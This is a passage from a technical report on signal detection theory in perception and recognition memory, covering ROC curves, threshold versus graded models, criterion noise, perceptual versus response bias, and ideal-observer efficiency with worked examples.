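Now consider the yes/no task again. Lowering the criterion by a tiny amount dx raises the false-alarm rate by f(x) dx. On the ROC plot, f(x) dx is therefore the width of a thin vertical strip under the curve, and H(x) is its height. Adding up the strips gives the whole area:

P(correct) = ∫ H dF = AUC, with F running from 0 to 1

The derivation requires that the inputs produce the same distributions of internal responses in both tasks, that the two internal responses on a forced-choice trial are independent, and that the observer chooses the larger one. The distributions need not be normal. An experimenter can measure the area under the ROC curve with yes/no trials, then check the prediction with forced-choice trials without fitting any parameters.

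Observers who don't compare the two items would score below the prediction. If they judge only the left-hand item and choose the right-hand one whenever the left seems new, their accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, just as in the yes/no task. The listener with H = 0.80 and F = 0.15 would get 82.5% right instead of the 91% the equal-variance model predicts. A preference for one side would also reduce accuracy.

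Kellen, Singmann and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Violations in Forced-Choice Recognition Judgments*, looked for such failures in data from 63 people who had each studied 280 words and then rated single words and pairs of words in a mixed order. A standard model with normal distributions fitted both kinds of trial well. Two other models, in which people sometimes relied on the left-hand word alone, hardly improved the fit, and for more than half the participants the estimated share of such trials was zero. Simulations indicated that the test would have detected this behaviour at least 97% of the time if everyone had relied on the left-hand word alone for 20% of the pairs.

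This is good evidence that people normally compare the two words, even though some seemed to ignore the right-hand one in the experiment that put the words at opposite edges of the screen. It is weaker evidence for the general form of the area theorem, because the fitted models assumed normality, which the theorem doesn't require.

### Five properties of signal detection models

In *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) took the same approach further. They identified five properties of existing signal detection models, derived a testable consequence of each, and checked it in a recognition experiment. None of the properties specifies a normal distribution.

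Under a random-scale representation, every item on a trial has a value on one internal axis, these values vary from trial to trial, and people choose the item with the highest value. This limits how accuracy can fall as an experimenter adds new items to a forced-choice trial with one old item. An added item causes an error only when the old item's value is higher than those of all the other new items but lower than that of the added one. This becomes rarer as the number of items grows, so each addition must lower accuracy by no more than the one before. If people's accuracy fell by increasing amounts instead, the model would be wrong whatever distributions it assumed. For an observer with a d′ of 1.88, accuracy falls by 9 percentage points, from 100% with the old item alone to 91% with two items, and then by about 6 points, to 84.5% with three.

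Latent-variable independence means that the internal responses to different items vary independently. If they do, accuracy with two, three, four and more items gives different averages over the same yes/no ROC curve. With enough of these averages, researchers can reconstruct the curve without asking for confidence ratings or trying to change anyone's bias.

A model has likelihood-ratio monotonicity if a higher internal response always makes it more likely that the item is old. The slope of the ROC curve at any criterion is the density of the signal distribution there divided by the density of the no-signal distribution. Monotonicity therefore requires the curve to get steadily flatter from left to right. Stretching the internal-response axis changes both densities by the same factor at each point, so the slope stays the same.

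An ROC curve is asymmetric when its two halves are not mirror images across the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Researchers can detect this without ratings by comparing how well people pick out one old item from two new ones with how well they pick out one new item from two old ones. If the curve is symmetric, accuracy should be equal on the two tasks. With the distributions in Rouder and colleagues' example, accuracy would be 73.5% for finding the old item and 71.2% for finding the new one.

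The remaining property, non-threshold representation, means that the internal response is graded instead of all-or-none.

Kellen and colleagues concluded that their results together give signal detection models of recognition memory a strong empirical foundation. That conclusion applies to the family of models, but not to the usual formula for d′. The formula assumes equal variance, which predicts a symmetric ROC curve, so evidence of asymmetry counts against the formula while supporting signal detection theory in general.

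One set of experiments has since challenged the asymmetry test. People were worse at identifying targets when the targets were new than when they were old. They may use different memory information when looking for a new item than when looking for an old one, and if so, unequal accuracy would no longer show that the ROC curve is asymmetric. In *ROC Asymmetry and the Target-Probe Invariance Assumption in Recognition Memory*, Meyer-Grant, Kellen and colleagues suspected that people had sometimes guessed when they detected no target. They reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment in which every trial contained a target. The results supported the guessing explanation, so the original test stands.

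The approach has also worked outside long-term memory. *Examining the Signal-Detection Account of Visual Working Memory* reports forced-choice experiments in which people's answers satisfied the random-scale constraints. The ROC curves reconstructed from those answers were curved and asymmetric. The curvature counts against capacity estimates based on H − F, and the asymmetry rules out equal-variance d′ for these data.

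### Threshold models and curved rating ROCs

The all-or-none model, in which the observer either detects what is there or guesses, belongs to a family called threshold models. Memory researchers mostly use the two-high-threshold model, which allows the probability of detecting an old item, D₁, to differ from the probability of detecting that an item is new, D₀. With g as the probability of guessing "old" when detection fails:

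H = D₁ + (1 − D₁)g

F = (1 − D₀)g

As g rises from 0 to 1, these equations trace a straight line from (F, H) = (0, D₁) to (1 − D₀, 1). ROC curves from confidence ratings are almost always curved, but this does not by itself show that threshold models are wrong.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the straight line describes yes/no answers, and a threshold model can connect its internal states to confidence ratings in many ways. Take an observer who detects half the signals and also detects the absence of a signal on half the no-signal trials. After detecting a signal, the observer answers "sure yes" 70% of the time and "probably yes" 30% of the time. After detecting that there is none, the observer answers "sure no" and "probably no" in the same proportions. When guessing, the observer uses the four ratings, from "sure yes" to "sure no", 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the time. The rating ROC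 then has these points:

| Ratings counted as "yes" | F | H | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure yes" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| "Sure yes" and "probably yes" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| All except "sure no" | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.39 |

This observer has no graded internal response, yet the curve bends just as the equal-variance model predicts, and d′ barely changes along it. A researcher with these data would probably conclude that the equal-variance model was right.

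The area theorem doesn't exclude threshold models either. We can treat "detected as new", "not detected" and "detected as old" as three values on an internal axis, with the observer guessing when two items tie. For the listener with H = 0.80 and F = 0.15, the simple all-or-none model predicts 94% correct in forced choice, which equals the area under its straight-line ROC. The equal-variance model predicts 91%. The theorem holds for both models, though a large forced-choice experiment could distinguish them.

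### ROC curves from changes in bias

Experimenters can avoid the problem with ratings by collecting only yes/no answers and varying the observer's bias. The threshold model then has to produce a straight ROC curve.

When Levi and colleagues used instructions to change people's bias, H − F often differed between the two tests even though memory seemed nearly equal. That is evidence against the version of the model in which D₁ and D₀ are equal, since H − F would then stay constant. It is only a weak test of the version with separate values, because a straight line can usually pass through two points.

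The graded account has clearer support in vision. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold Are Independent* describes mice detecting flashes near the limit of their vision. Their hit and false-alarm rates varied within and between sessions, and signal detection theory accounted for the variation. Its estimates of the visual threshold were independent of response bias, unlike those from a threshold model.

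In recognition memory, ROC curves from bias manipulations have not settled the matter. Interpreting them depends on the manipulation changing only bias, and it may change more than that. *Do Models for Paired-Word Recognition Capture Manipulations in the Way They Are Meant to Do?* reports experiments that varied payoffs and how often each kind of item appeared. Within the threshold model, these changes also affected the estimates of memory retrieval. If people try harder to remember when the payoffs change, the points no longer belong to one ROC curve, and we can't infer much from whether they form a bend or a straight line.

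### Tests that do not rely on the shape of the curve

Researchers have therefore looked for predictions that hold for every version of one theory and fail for the other. *Signal Detection and Threshold Modeling of Confidence-Rating ROCs* (Kellen and Klauer, 2015) tested such a prediction using people's confidence when they wrongly call a studied word new. In a threshold model, studied words are never detected as new, so people who make this error must have failed to detect the word and guessed. Their confidence should not depend on how well the word was studied. If memory strength is graded, missed words that were studied better should usually fall closer to the criterion, so people should be less confident in calling them new. The results favoured discrete states, according to the University of Basel.

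Ranking tasks point the other way. Suppose a person sees one studied word and two new ones and ranks them from most to least likely to be old. In the threshold model, if the studied word doesn't come first, the person has failed to detect it and has no information about it. How often it then comes second can depend on how well people detect new words, but not on how well they studied the old one. If people never detect new words, it comes second half the time. If the internal response is graded, the person still has some information about a studied word that doesn't come first, so it will often come second, and more often after better study. Under the equal-variance model, when the studied word doesn't come first, it comes second 69% of the time if d′ is 1 and 81% of the time if d′ is 1.88.

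In 2014, Kellen and Klauer ran a ranking experiment whose results fitted signal detection models and contradicted the two-high-threshold model. In 2022, Malejka and colleagues defended the threshold model by proposing that detection depends on the contrast between the items on display. A strongly remembered word would then make the new words beside it easier to detect as new, which would explain the result. *Ranking Tasks in Recognition Memory* reports a direct test of this defence. If contrast with a single old word drives detection, people should become less likely to reject each new word correctly as the number of new words grows. The experiment found the opposite, as signal detection models predict.

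The evidence is mixed. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* notes that people seem to use graded evidence when they rank words or faces, but discrete states when they give old/new or forced-choice answers with confidence ratings. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* reports that threshold models balanced fit and simplicity better when people judged two words together. To reconcile the findings, it suggests that memory may supply a graded signal that people reduce to a few categories when the task requires no more.

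That seems the most plausible reading, because a ranking experiment can reveal graded information only if the observer has it, and the same observer can easily fail to use it in a simpler task. It also means that a good fit by a threshold model is evidence about the information that reached the answers in that task, and the observer may have had more.

### Measuring without specifying the distributions

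All these tests avoid assuming a shape for the distributions. Dunn and Anderson (2023), in *Measurement of memory*, try to estimate the shape instead. In the normal model, z(share of "old" answers) equals memory strength minus the criterion, with both measured in standard deviations. Their method, monotonic linear regression, replaces z with an unknown increasing function. In outline, it gives each study condition a weight, adds the weights that apply, and searches for weights whose sums fall in the same order as the observed response rates.

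Dunn and Anderson applied the method to three recognition experiments in which people studied items one, two or four times. The experiments also compared seeing with hearing the items, reading with generating them, and full with divided attention. The results agreed with signal detection theory's predictions, but the recovered distributions were not normal. They propose replacing d′ with each condition's regression weight as the measure of memory strength.

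Egan's argument still applies to any single ROC curve, so the method gets its information about shape from the assumption that the effects of different conditions add up along the internal axis. Stretching the axis unevenly would generally destroy this additivity, so far fewer axes remain acceptable. The assumption can also fail, since some patterns of response rates fit no set of additive weights, and Dunn and Anderson report that their method does not recover the distributions when a different kind of model generated the data. Because it can fail, additivity is a better basis for choosing an axis than normality, but it requires data from several related conditions and cannot help with a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

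## Telling sensory noise, decision noise and bias apart

So far this report has treated the criterion as a cut-off that stays fixed unless the experimenter changes the payoffs or counts different ratings as "yes". But it may also vary from trial to trial. A listener may need a fairly loud impression to say "yes" on one trial and accept a fainter one on the next, for no particular reason. Psychologists call this criterion noise or decision noise. It makes observers look less sensitive than they are, and researchers disagree about how much of it there is.

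### What a wavering criterion does to d′

Suppose the internal response has a standard deviation of σ_sensory on both kinds of trial, and that its two means are Δμ apart. Suppose also that the criterion varies from trial to trial, independently of the internal response, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ_criterion. The observer says "yes" when the internal response minus the criterion is above zero. The variance of this difference is the sum of the two variances, while its two means are still Δμ apart. The usual formula, z(H) − z(F), therefore gives:

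observed d′ = Δμ / √(σ_sensory² + σ_criterion²)

Suppose Δμ is 2 and σ_sensory is 1. With a fixed criterion midway between the means, the hit rate is 0.84, the false-alarm rate is 0.16 and d′ is 2. If the criterion varies across trials with a standard deviation of 1, the rates become 0.76 and 0.24, and d′ falls to 1.41, although the internal responses are the same. The measured c shrinks by the same factor, so a biased observer also looks less biased.

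One run of yes/no data can't separate the two noise terms under the square root, because the answers depend only on their sum. A d′ of 1.41 could equally come from a steady criterion and means 1.41 apart. The convention of setting the standard deviation to 1 hides this problem. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* points out that this value is essentially an arbitrary choice. The unit it defines contains both kinds of noise. More trials would give a more precise estimate of the total but wouldn't separate the two.

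A full ROC curve doesn't separate sensory noise from decision noise either. Wickelgren showed in 1968 that the z-ROC stays straight as long as criterion noise is the same at every criterion (reviewed in Cabrera, Lu and Dosher, 2015, *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks*). Its slope moves closer to 1, because criterion noise adds the same variance to both distributions. Memory researchers usually take a slope of 0.8 to mean that the standard deviation of memory strength is 25% larger for studied words than for new ones. If criterion noise had the same standard deviation as memory strength for new words, the same slope would mean it was 46% larger for studied words.

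### The case for criterion noise, and the replies

Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons why early signal detection theorists left out criterion noise. A wavering criterion lowers accuracy, so a sensible observer would not choose one, and the usual analyses could not have detected it.

Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal detection with criterion noise*, doubt that observers can keep their criterion fixed. People have to hold it in memory, where they can forget or distort it. Their successive answers are also correlated, which we would not expect if each answer depended only on that trial's stimulus and a fixed criterion. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, describe similar evidence from monkeys, whose hit and false-alarm rates drifted slowly during sessions of several hours, along with activity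 in their visual and prefrontal cortex.

Confidence ratings may add noise of their own. If people hold the boundary between "yes" and "no" fairly steady but are less consistent about what counts as "sure" or "probably", the rating ROC would peak at the yes/no boundary and sag on either side of it. Researchers have observed such peaks, and some attribute them to this inconsistency. If they are right, the shape of a rating ROC partly reflects how people use the scale, not just the internal distributions.

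To measure criterion noise in memory, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to judge groups of one, two or four words at a time. If people average the memory strengths of the words in a group, the noise in those strengths partly cancels out. Criterion noise doesn't, because each group still gets one judgement. For groups of n words that are all old or all new:

observed d′ = Δμ / √(σ_sensory²/n + σ_criterion²)

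The table applies this formula to two observers who have the same d′ for single words.

| Words in the group | d′ with a steady criterion (Δμ = 1.41, σ_sensory = 1) | d′ with a wavering criterion (Δμ = 2, both standard deviations 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.79 |

A model with averaging fitted the data best, and Benjamin and colleagues concluded that criterion noise was "not trivial in magnitude". Their estimate of that noise depends on people using every word in a group. Someone who reads only two words out of four would also gain less from larger groups than the steady-criterion formula predicts, and the model would count the shortfall as criterion noise.

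In 2012, Kellen, Klauer and Singmann reanalysed these data and ran new experiments based on forced choice, where the observer compares items with one another and needs no criterion. In the example with Δμ = 2, the area under the yes/no ROC is only 0.84 when the criterion varies, but the observer would pick the right item out of two 92% of the time. Criterion noise should therefore make the yes/no area smaller than the proportion correct in forced choice. The researchers combined confidence ratings with a task in which people ranked four items, fitted one model to both, and found almost no criterion noise.

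Benjamin replied in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* (2013) that the original case had also rested on long-standing puzzles in recognition research. Cabrera and colleagues object more specifically that the forced-choice method assumes people compare the items without bias or decision noise. If the comparison is noisy too, the model will attribute that noise to the memories and underestimate criterion noise in the rating task. Criterion noise could therefore still be large, but only if forced choice involves a comparable amount of decision noise. Nobody in this exchange has shown that it does, so for recognition memory it is safer to assume that criterion noise is small.

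### Presenting the same stimuli twice

Experimenters can also measure how often observers answer differently when the same stimulus is repeated. In a double-pass experiment, the experimenter might record 500 bursts of hiss, each with its own random waveform, and play the whole set to a listener twice. Some bursts happen to sound more like the tone than others, and they should do so both times. If the listener's answer to a burst changes, the change must come from the listener.

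The variation behind the answers then has a part that repeats with the burst, σ_external², and a part that is new at each hearing, σ_internal². The correlation between the two hearings is:

r = σ_external² / (σ_external² + σ_internal²)

If both parts are normal and the listener says "yes" to half the bursts, the share of bursts that get the same answer twice is:

agreement = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

Agreement is 67% when the internal and external noise have equal standard deviations, 80% when the internal standard deviation is half as large as the external one, and 56% when it is twice as large. The calculation has to allow for bias, because a listener who says "yes" to nearly every burst will usually repeat their answer. With 500 bursts and equal standard deviations, the estimated ratio of internal to external noise would fall between about 0.80 and 1.27 in 95% of experiments from sampling error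 alone.

The method assumes that a given burst changes the internal response by the same amount each time. That is plausible for hiss but not for words in a memory test, because seeing a word in the first pass makes it more familiar in the second. If answers depend partly on the previous trial, playing the bursts in the same order twice will raise agreement between the two passes and make internal noise look smaller than it is, so some experimenters shuffle the order.

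Agreement separates the observer's noise from noise in the stimulus, but σ_internal² still combines encoding noise with criterion noise. Cabrera and colleagues count five unknowns (the signal mean, the average criterion, the criterion noise, and the encoding noise on signal and on no-signal trials) but only four measurements (the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, and agreement on each kind of trial).

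### Adding confidence ratings

Cabrera and colleagues get the missing measurements by collecting confidence ratings on every pass. A scale with three ratings has two criteria, which raises the number of unknowns to seven, but it yields ten measurements. Four come from how often people use each rating, and six from how ratings of the same stimulus pair up across passes. Extra encoding noise on signal trials makes ratings less consistent on those trials only, whereas a criterion that varies between trials affects both signal and noise trials, and affects some pairs of ratings more than others.

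The separation depends on the criteria varying independently. If a listener became more cautious on some trials, all the criteria would rise together. This would change the ratings in exactly the same way as a drop in the internal response, so the model would classify it as encoding noise. The model also needs a rule for trials on which the criteria fall out of order, such as when the cut-off for "sure yes" drops below the one for "probably yes". Cabrera and colleagues tried three such rules.

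They tested the method on simulated observers, running 250 experiments for each combination of settings. Each experiment had four or six passes of 250 to 1,000 trials. When the fitted model used the same rule as the observer, the median estimates were very close to the true values. More trials generally made the estimates more accurate when the model used the right rule, but generally didn't when it used the wrong one. For observers who followed the main rule, the correct model fitted better than its rivals in at least 91% of simulations with the fewest trials and 97% with the most. For observers who followed another of the rules, those figures were only 60% and 80%.

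These simulations were an easy test because each search for the best estimates started close to the true values, which researchers with real data don't know. The results show that a search can recover the true values from nearby, but they are weaker evidence that it would find them from further away.

Cabrera and colleagues then ran the experiment with two people, who looked for a striped patch in visual noise. With three possible ratings, letting the criteria vary did not significantly improve the model's fit. With five, it did for both observers, and the sensory estimates stayed the same. This suggests that criterion noise grows with the number of response options and may be negligible in simple tasks. However, a model with fixed criteria and occasional lapses of attention fitted the five-rating data about equally well, and two observers are too few to generalise from.

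### Following the criterion over time

Vloeberghs and colleagues use the order of the trials instead of repeated stimuli. Their model assumes that the criterion drifts, so that its position on one trial resembles its position on the last, while sensory noise is new each time. In a simple version with one stimulus variable:

P("yes" on trial t) = f(w × stimulus + x_t)

x_t = b + a × x_(t−1) + new random variation

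Here f converts any number into a probability, and w is the observer's sensitivity to the stimulus. x_t is the observer's current readiness to say "yes", so it rises when the criterion falls. The constant b allows for an overall leaning toward "yes" or "no". The parameter a, between 0 and 1, determines how long a fluctuation lasts. If a is 0, the criterion varies independently from trial to trial, and the order of the answers carries no information about it. If a is near 1, the criterion drifts slowly, producing runs of trials with unusually many "yes" or "no" answers.

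Earlier models of this kind used tens of thousands of trials and fixed a in advance. Vloeberghs and colleagues estimate a for each person, using a hierarchical Bayesian method that draws on data from the whole group to make individual estimates more stable. In simulated groups of 50 people with only 500 trials per person, the estimated weights, which include sensitivity to the stimulus, correlated above 0.98 with the true ones. In one typical group, the estimated path of the criterion correlated with the true path at about 0.84 on average, with a range of 0.59 to 0.96 across individuals. Estimates of a were less reliable, with a correlation of 0.70 at 500 trials per person and 0.94 at 5,000.

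Vloeberghs and colleagues fitted a version of the model with a fixed criterion to the same kind of data. It underestimated sensitivity, as the formula for observed d′ predicts, and overestimated how much each answer influenced the next. A drifting criterion makes people repeat answers, which can look like a habit of copying the previous one. The full model recovered both values correctly.

In real data from 20 people with 2,790 trials each, a ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, so a fluctuation shrinks by half in roughly 3 to 17 trials. The simulated observers all followed the model's equations, so these values are informative only if the model is right about the kind of drift. The model also assumes that sensitivity stays constant, so its estimates would be wrong for a session in which attention to the stimulus varies.

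### Perceptual bias and response bias

The drift model can't distinguish a listener who becomes more willing to say "yes" from one who temporarily hears everything as louder. The same ambiguity affects c. Researchers often take a change in d′ as evidence that perception changed, and a change in c alone as evidence that the decision changed. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues show why the inference from c fails.

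Their example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails at its ends than with inward-pointing ones. They simulated ten observers who judged whether lines of 5 and 7 cm were "long" or "short". Perceived length varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the tails raised or lowered it by 13%. The criterion stayed at 6 cm throughout, so the observers had no response bias, yet the tails changed c and not d′.

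Suppose that outward tails add 0.78 cm to the perceived length of both lines and inward tails subtract the same amount, which is 13% of the 6 cm midpoint. With outward tails, observers call 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones "long". With inward tails, the figures are 57% and 7%. In both cases d′ is 1.67, but c goes from −0.65 to 0.65. Now suppose instead that the tails have no effect on perception, and that observers lower their criterion to 5.22 cm for outward tails and raise it to 6.78 cm for inward ones. All four percentages stay the same, because c measures the criterion's position relative to the two distributions, and moving the distributions one way has the same effect as moving the criterion the other way.

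The argument holds only if the illusion shifts both distributions equally. If the tails changed each line's perceived length by 13%, outward tails would also increase the perceived difference between the lines. If noise stayed constant, d′ would then be 1.88 with outward tails and 1.45 with inward ones. Witt and colleagues mention a pilot study in which the tails had no detectable effect on how finely people could discriminate lengths, which supports an equal shift. Their main results are simulated, but the point is mathematical and does not depend on how people see the illusion.

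Some published conclusions depend on whether a change in c can come from perception as well as from decisions. When two moving discs meet, people more often report that they bounced off each other if a sound plays at that moment. Grove and colleagues found in 2012 that the sound changed c but not d′, and concluded that it affected decisions. The result is just as consistent with the sound making the discs look as if they bounced. In another illusion, two beeps make a single flash look like two. Witt and colleagues calculated from published accuracy scores that d′ was similar with one beep and two (0.83 and 0.73), while c differed greatly (about 0.62 and −1.04 in standard units; their formula omits the factor of −½). Yet other kinds of experiment had already made a convincing case that this illusion is perceptual.

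### Designs that can separate the two biases

Witt and colleagues suggest using trials on which the signal is truly absent. A manipulation that can change only how the signal looks will shift the signal distribution and leave the no-signal distribution where it was. They say that a perceptual bias will appear in d′, and that c will reflect only the decision. The claim about c needs correcting for the standard version, which measures the criterion from the midpoint between the distributions. If an observer has a d′ of 2 and no bias, and the signal weakens so that d′ drops to 1.5, the midpoint moves and c rises from 0 to 0.25 even though the criterion has not moved. The false-alarm rate is a better guide because it depends only on the criterion and the no-signal distribution. If it stays constant, the criterion probably has not moved.

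This design doesn't work for the Müller-Lyer illusion, where every trial contains a line, and it fails if the manipulation affects what people experience on blank trials. For such cases, Witt and colleagues recommend reducing the opportunity for response bias, or adding brain imaging or indirect and action-based measures. For example, an experimenter might measure how far people open their hand to grasp a line-shaped object. A preference for the word "long" shouldn't affect how far the hand opens, although grasping may also rely on different visual information from the verbal judgement.

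### Bias in two dimensions

The ambiguity becomes harder to spot when observers judge two properties at once. Suppose on each trial a person sees a dim or bright light, hears a soft or loud tone, and reports both. General recognition theory, the multidimensional version of signal detection theory, represents each trial as a point whose coordinates are perceived loudness and perceived brightness. Researchers use it to ask whether the light changes how loud the tone seems (a failure of perceptual separability) or how loud it must seem before the person says "loud" (a failure of decisional separability).

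Suppose a person's internal response to a tone, x, averages 0 for soft tones and 2 for loud ones, whatever the light. Their response to a light, y, averages 0 for dim lights and 2 for bright ones, whatever the tone. Both responses have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently. The person says "bright" when y is above 1, and "loud" when x + 0.5y is above 1.5. They perceive the two properties separately, but a bright light makes them more willing to say "loud".

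Suppose we now define a new loudness, u = x + 0.5y. The person says "loud" whenever u is above 1.5, regardless of the light, so the decisions are separable. But u averages 1 higher when the light is bright, so a bright light makes tones seem louder. Perceived loudness and brightness are also now correlated at 0.45 across trials with the same tone and light. Both descriptions give the same probability for each of the four answers to each of the four stimuli, so no amount of data from this experiment could distinguish them.

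Silbert and Thomas (2013) showed that this is a general problem for models with normal distributions and straight decision boundaries. If the boundaries tilt, a linear change of axes can align them with the axes while keeping the distributions normal. This moves the interaction from the decision to perception, much as stretching a single axis changes the distributions behind an ROC curve without changing the curve. A finding that decisions are separable may therefore reflect only the researcher's choice of axes. Asking for more than two levels of loudness can help if the boundaries between levels tilt by different amounts, because no single linear change of axes can then align them all.

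## Whether the same d′ means the same thing in different observers

Choosing an axis is harder when comparing observers, because each observer has its own internal axis. Researchers still compare d′ across people, species and machines, and so treat it as observer-invariant, which means that a given value has the same meaning for every observer.

People who say that the same d′ means the same thing may be making any of three claims. The first is that an observer's d′ stays the same when the observer moves the criterion. The second is that two observers with equal d′ discriminate equally well internally. The third is that an observer's d′ in one task carries over to another. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and different experiments provide evidence about each.

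### When one observer moves the criterion

An early study of acupuncture shows why researchers want a measure that doesn't depend on the criterion. *Theory of signal detection*, a page from an online psychology textbook, describes how Clark and Yang (1974) measured d′ for painful stimulation before and during treatment, under various conditions designed to bias people's answers. During treatment, people were less inclined to report pain, but their d′ did not change. Clark and Yang concluded that acupuncture had affected people's willingness to report pain, not their sensitivity to it.

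This conclusion goes too far, even if d′ were perfectly independent of the criterion. Suppose the needles dulled every stimulus by the same amount. People would really be in less pain and would report less, but they would tell the stimuli apart as well as before, so c would change and d′ would not, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion.

d′ itself stays the same when the criterion moves only if the two distributions have similar spreads, and in recognition memory they usually don't.

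### What two observers with the same d′ have in common

WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics exercise, compares two people who took a memory test. Anita has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, and Bob has 0.68 and 0.09. Both have a d′ of 1.81, and the exercise calls them "virtually identical in their sensitivity". This tie depends on assuming equal variances. With a zROC slope of 0.8, dₐ would be 1.88 for Anita and 1.70 for Bob. Even if the variances are equal, we still have to ask what Anita and Bob have in common.

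The unit of d′ is the standard deviation of the observer's own internal responses. Anita's responses might average 0 for new items and 1.81 for old ones, with a standard deviation of 1, while Bob's average 0 and 18.1, with a standard deviation of 10. Both have a d′ of 1.81 because their ratio of signal to noise is the same. Dividing all of Bob's internal responses and his criterion by 10 would not change his answer on any trial, so there is no difference here for a better experiment to find.

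Observers can have the same d′ for different reasons, and some of those differences affect behaviour. One person may have a noisy visual system but use all the information it provides, while another has a less noisy system but ignores most of the information. Their d′ could be the same in one experiment and differ when the stimulus changes. To tell them apart, researchers compare both with an external standard, such as the best performance the stimulus allows or a known amount of added noise.

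### The ideal observer and efficiency

An ideal observer is a mathematical observer that makes the best possible use of its input. Tanner reproduces a short proof of what it has to calculate. Let f_S(x) be the probability density of input x when the signal is present, and f_N(x) its density when the signal is absent. The observer must choose a set of inputs, A, that will receive the answer "yes". If W is the weight that false alarms carry relative to hits, the best choice of A maximises:

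P_S(A) − W·P_N(A) = ∫ [f_S(x) − W·f_N(x)] dx, taken over the inputs in A

The integral is largest when A includes every input for which the bracket is positive and excludes every input for which it is negative. The ideal observer therefore answers "yes" when the likelihood ratio, f_S(x)/f_N(x), is greater than W. Noise in the stimulus still causes errors, but the observer adds no noise of its own.

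Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall used this standard in 1958 to give d′ a physical meaning. As Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, explain, the square of their d′ is the signal-to-noise ratio at which an ideal observer would perform as well as the person under study. That ties d′ to noise in the stimulus, which an experimenter can measure. Tanner and Birdsall also introduced efficiency, η, the signal energy that the ideal observer needs divided by the energy that the real observer needs for the same performance. In terms of sensitivity, Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009), in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, give it as a ratio of squares:

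η = (d′ of the observer / d′ of the ideal observer)²

Two listeners can have the same d′ of 1.88 but differ greatly in how much of the available information they used. If an ideal observer would reach a d′ of 2 on the first listener's recordings, that listener's efficiency is 88%. The second listener's efficiency is only 22% if that listener heard clearer recordings, on which an ideal observer would reach 4.

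An efficiency below 100% means that the observer lost information, but it doesn't show where. Gold and colleagues describe how to narrow this down by building a known limitation into the ideal observer and seeing how much of the gap disappears. For example, a researcher can first add the blurring by the cornea and lens, then later stages of the visual system. The comparison can also show what information people use. If a person outperforms an ideal observer given only a flat version of a three-dimensional scene, the person must be using depth information.

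Equal efficiency is most informative about two observers when both are perfectly efficient. Only the likelihood ratio, or an increasing function of it, gives the best possible hit rate at every false-alarm rate, so two observers with 100% efficiency at every criterion must rank the inputs in the same order. Two observers with 22% efficiency can fall short in different ways, so they may rank the inputs differently.

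### Adding noise to the stimulus

External-noise experiments separate efficiency from the observer's internal noise. The experimenter adds random variation of a known size, such as visual static, and measures how much performance suffers. A simple model of the result is:

d′² = ηs² / (σ_ext² + σ_eq²)

Here s is the strength of the signal and σ_ext is the standard deviation of the added noise. σ_eq is the equivalent noise, the amount of external noise that would impair performance as much as the observer's internal noise does. In this formula η describes only how well the observer uses the noisy input, because σ_eq accounts for the internal noise separately. An observer who used only one of four equally informative parts of a picture would have an η of 0.25.

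Suppose s is 2. Observer A has an η of 1 and a σ_eq of 2, so A uses all the information but has a lot of internal noise. Observer B has an η of 0.25 and a σ_eq of 1. Without external noise, d′² is 4/4 for A and 1/1 for B, so both have a d′ of 1. The table shows how d′ changes for each observer as the experimenter adds external noise.

| External noise (σ_ext) | d′ of observer A | d′ of observer B | d′ of an ideal observer |
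|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

As the external noise grows, A's internal noise matters less, so A's performance approaches that of the ideal observer. B uses the input poorly, and adding external noise does not make that matter less. B's d′ therefore approaches half the ideal value, and the two observers have the same d′ only at the original noise level.

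In practice the experimenter knows neither η nor σ_eq and has to work them out. Rearranging the formula for a fixed d′ of 1 gives the signal energy that each observer needs:

s² = (σ_ext² + σ_eq²) / η

The required energy is a linear function of σ_ext², so two measurements determine it. Without external noise, both observers need an energy of 4. When σ_ext² is 4, A needs 8 and B needs 20. The energy rises by 1 per unit of σ_ext² in A and by 4 in B, which gives efficiencies of 1 and 0.25. Multiplying each efficiency by the original energy of 4 gives σ_eq², which is 4 for A and 1 for B.

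Pelli and Farell report that they know of no exception to the straight line when the added noise is white, meaning equally strong at all the spatial frequencies that matter. They advise adding enough noise to at least double the energy that the observer needs. Their results for reading single letters show what the separation can explain. Letters are harder to see away from the centre of gaze, but the efficiency of identifying them is the same there. By this analysis, peripheral vision is worse at the task because of its higher equivalent noise, and the brain uses the information it gets equally well. (Values of η need a check on conventions before anyone compares them. Some authors define it on a scale of contrast instead of energy, so that B would have an efficiency of 0.5.)

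### Is equivalent noise really noise?

The name is apt, because the method shows only that an observer "behaves as if" a constant noise added itself to the stimulus, in the words of *Contrast discrimination in noise* (1987). Suppose observer A's visual system weakens everything it receives by half before adding noise with a standard deviation of 1. With g for this gain and σ_int for the noise added afterwards, and full use of the input:

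d′² = (gs)² / (g²σ_ext² + σ_int²) = s² / (σ_ext² + σ_int²/g²)

The equivalent noise is σ_int/g, which is 2 when g is 0.5 and σ_int is 1. So A could have the same internal noise as B but a weaker response to the stimulus. Rescaling Bob's internal responses was harmless because it changed the signal and all the noise together. Here the gain reduces the signal but not the internal noise, so A is less sensitive. We can measure that loss of sensitivity from behaviour, but we can't tell whether lower gain or higher internal noise caused it.

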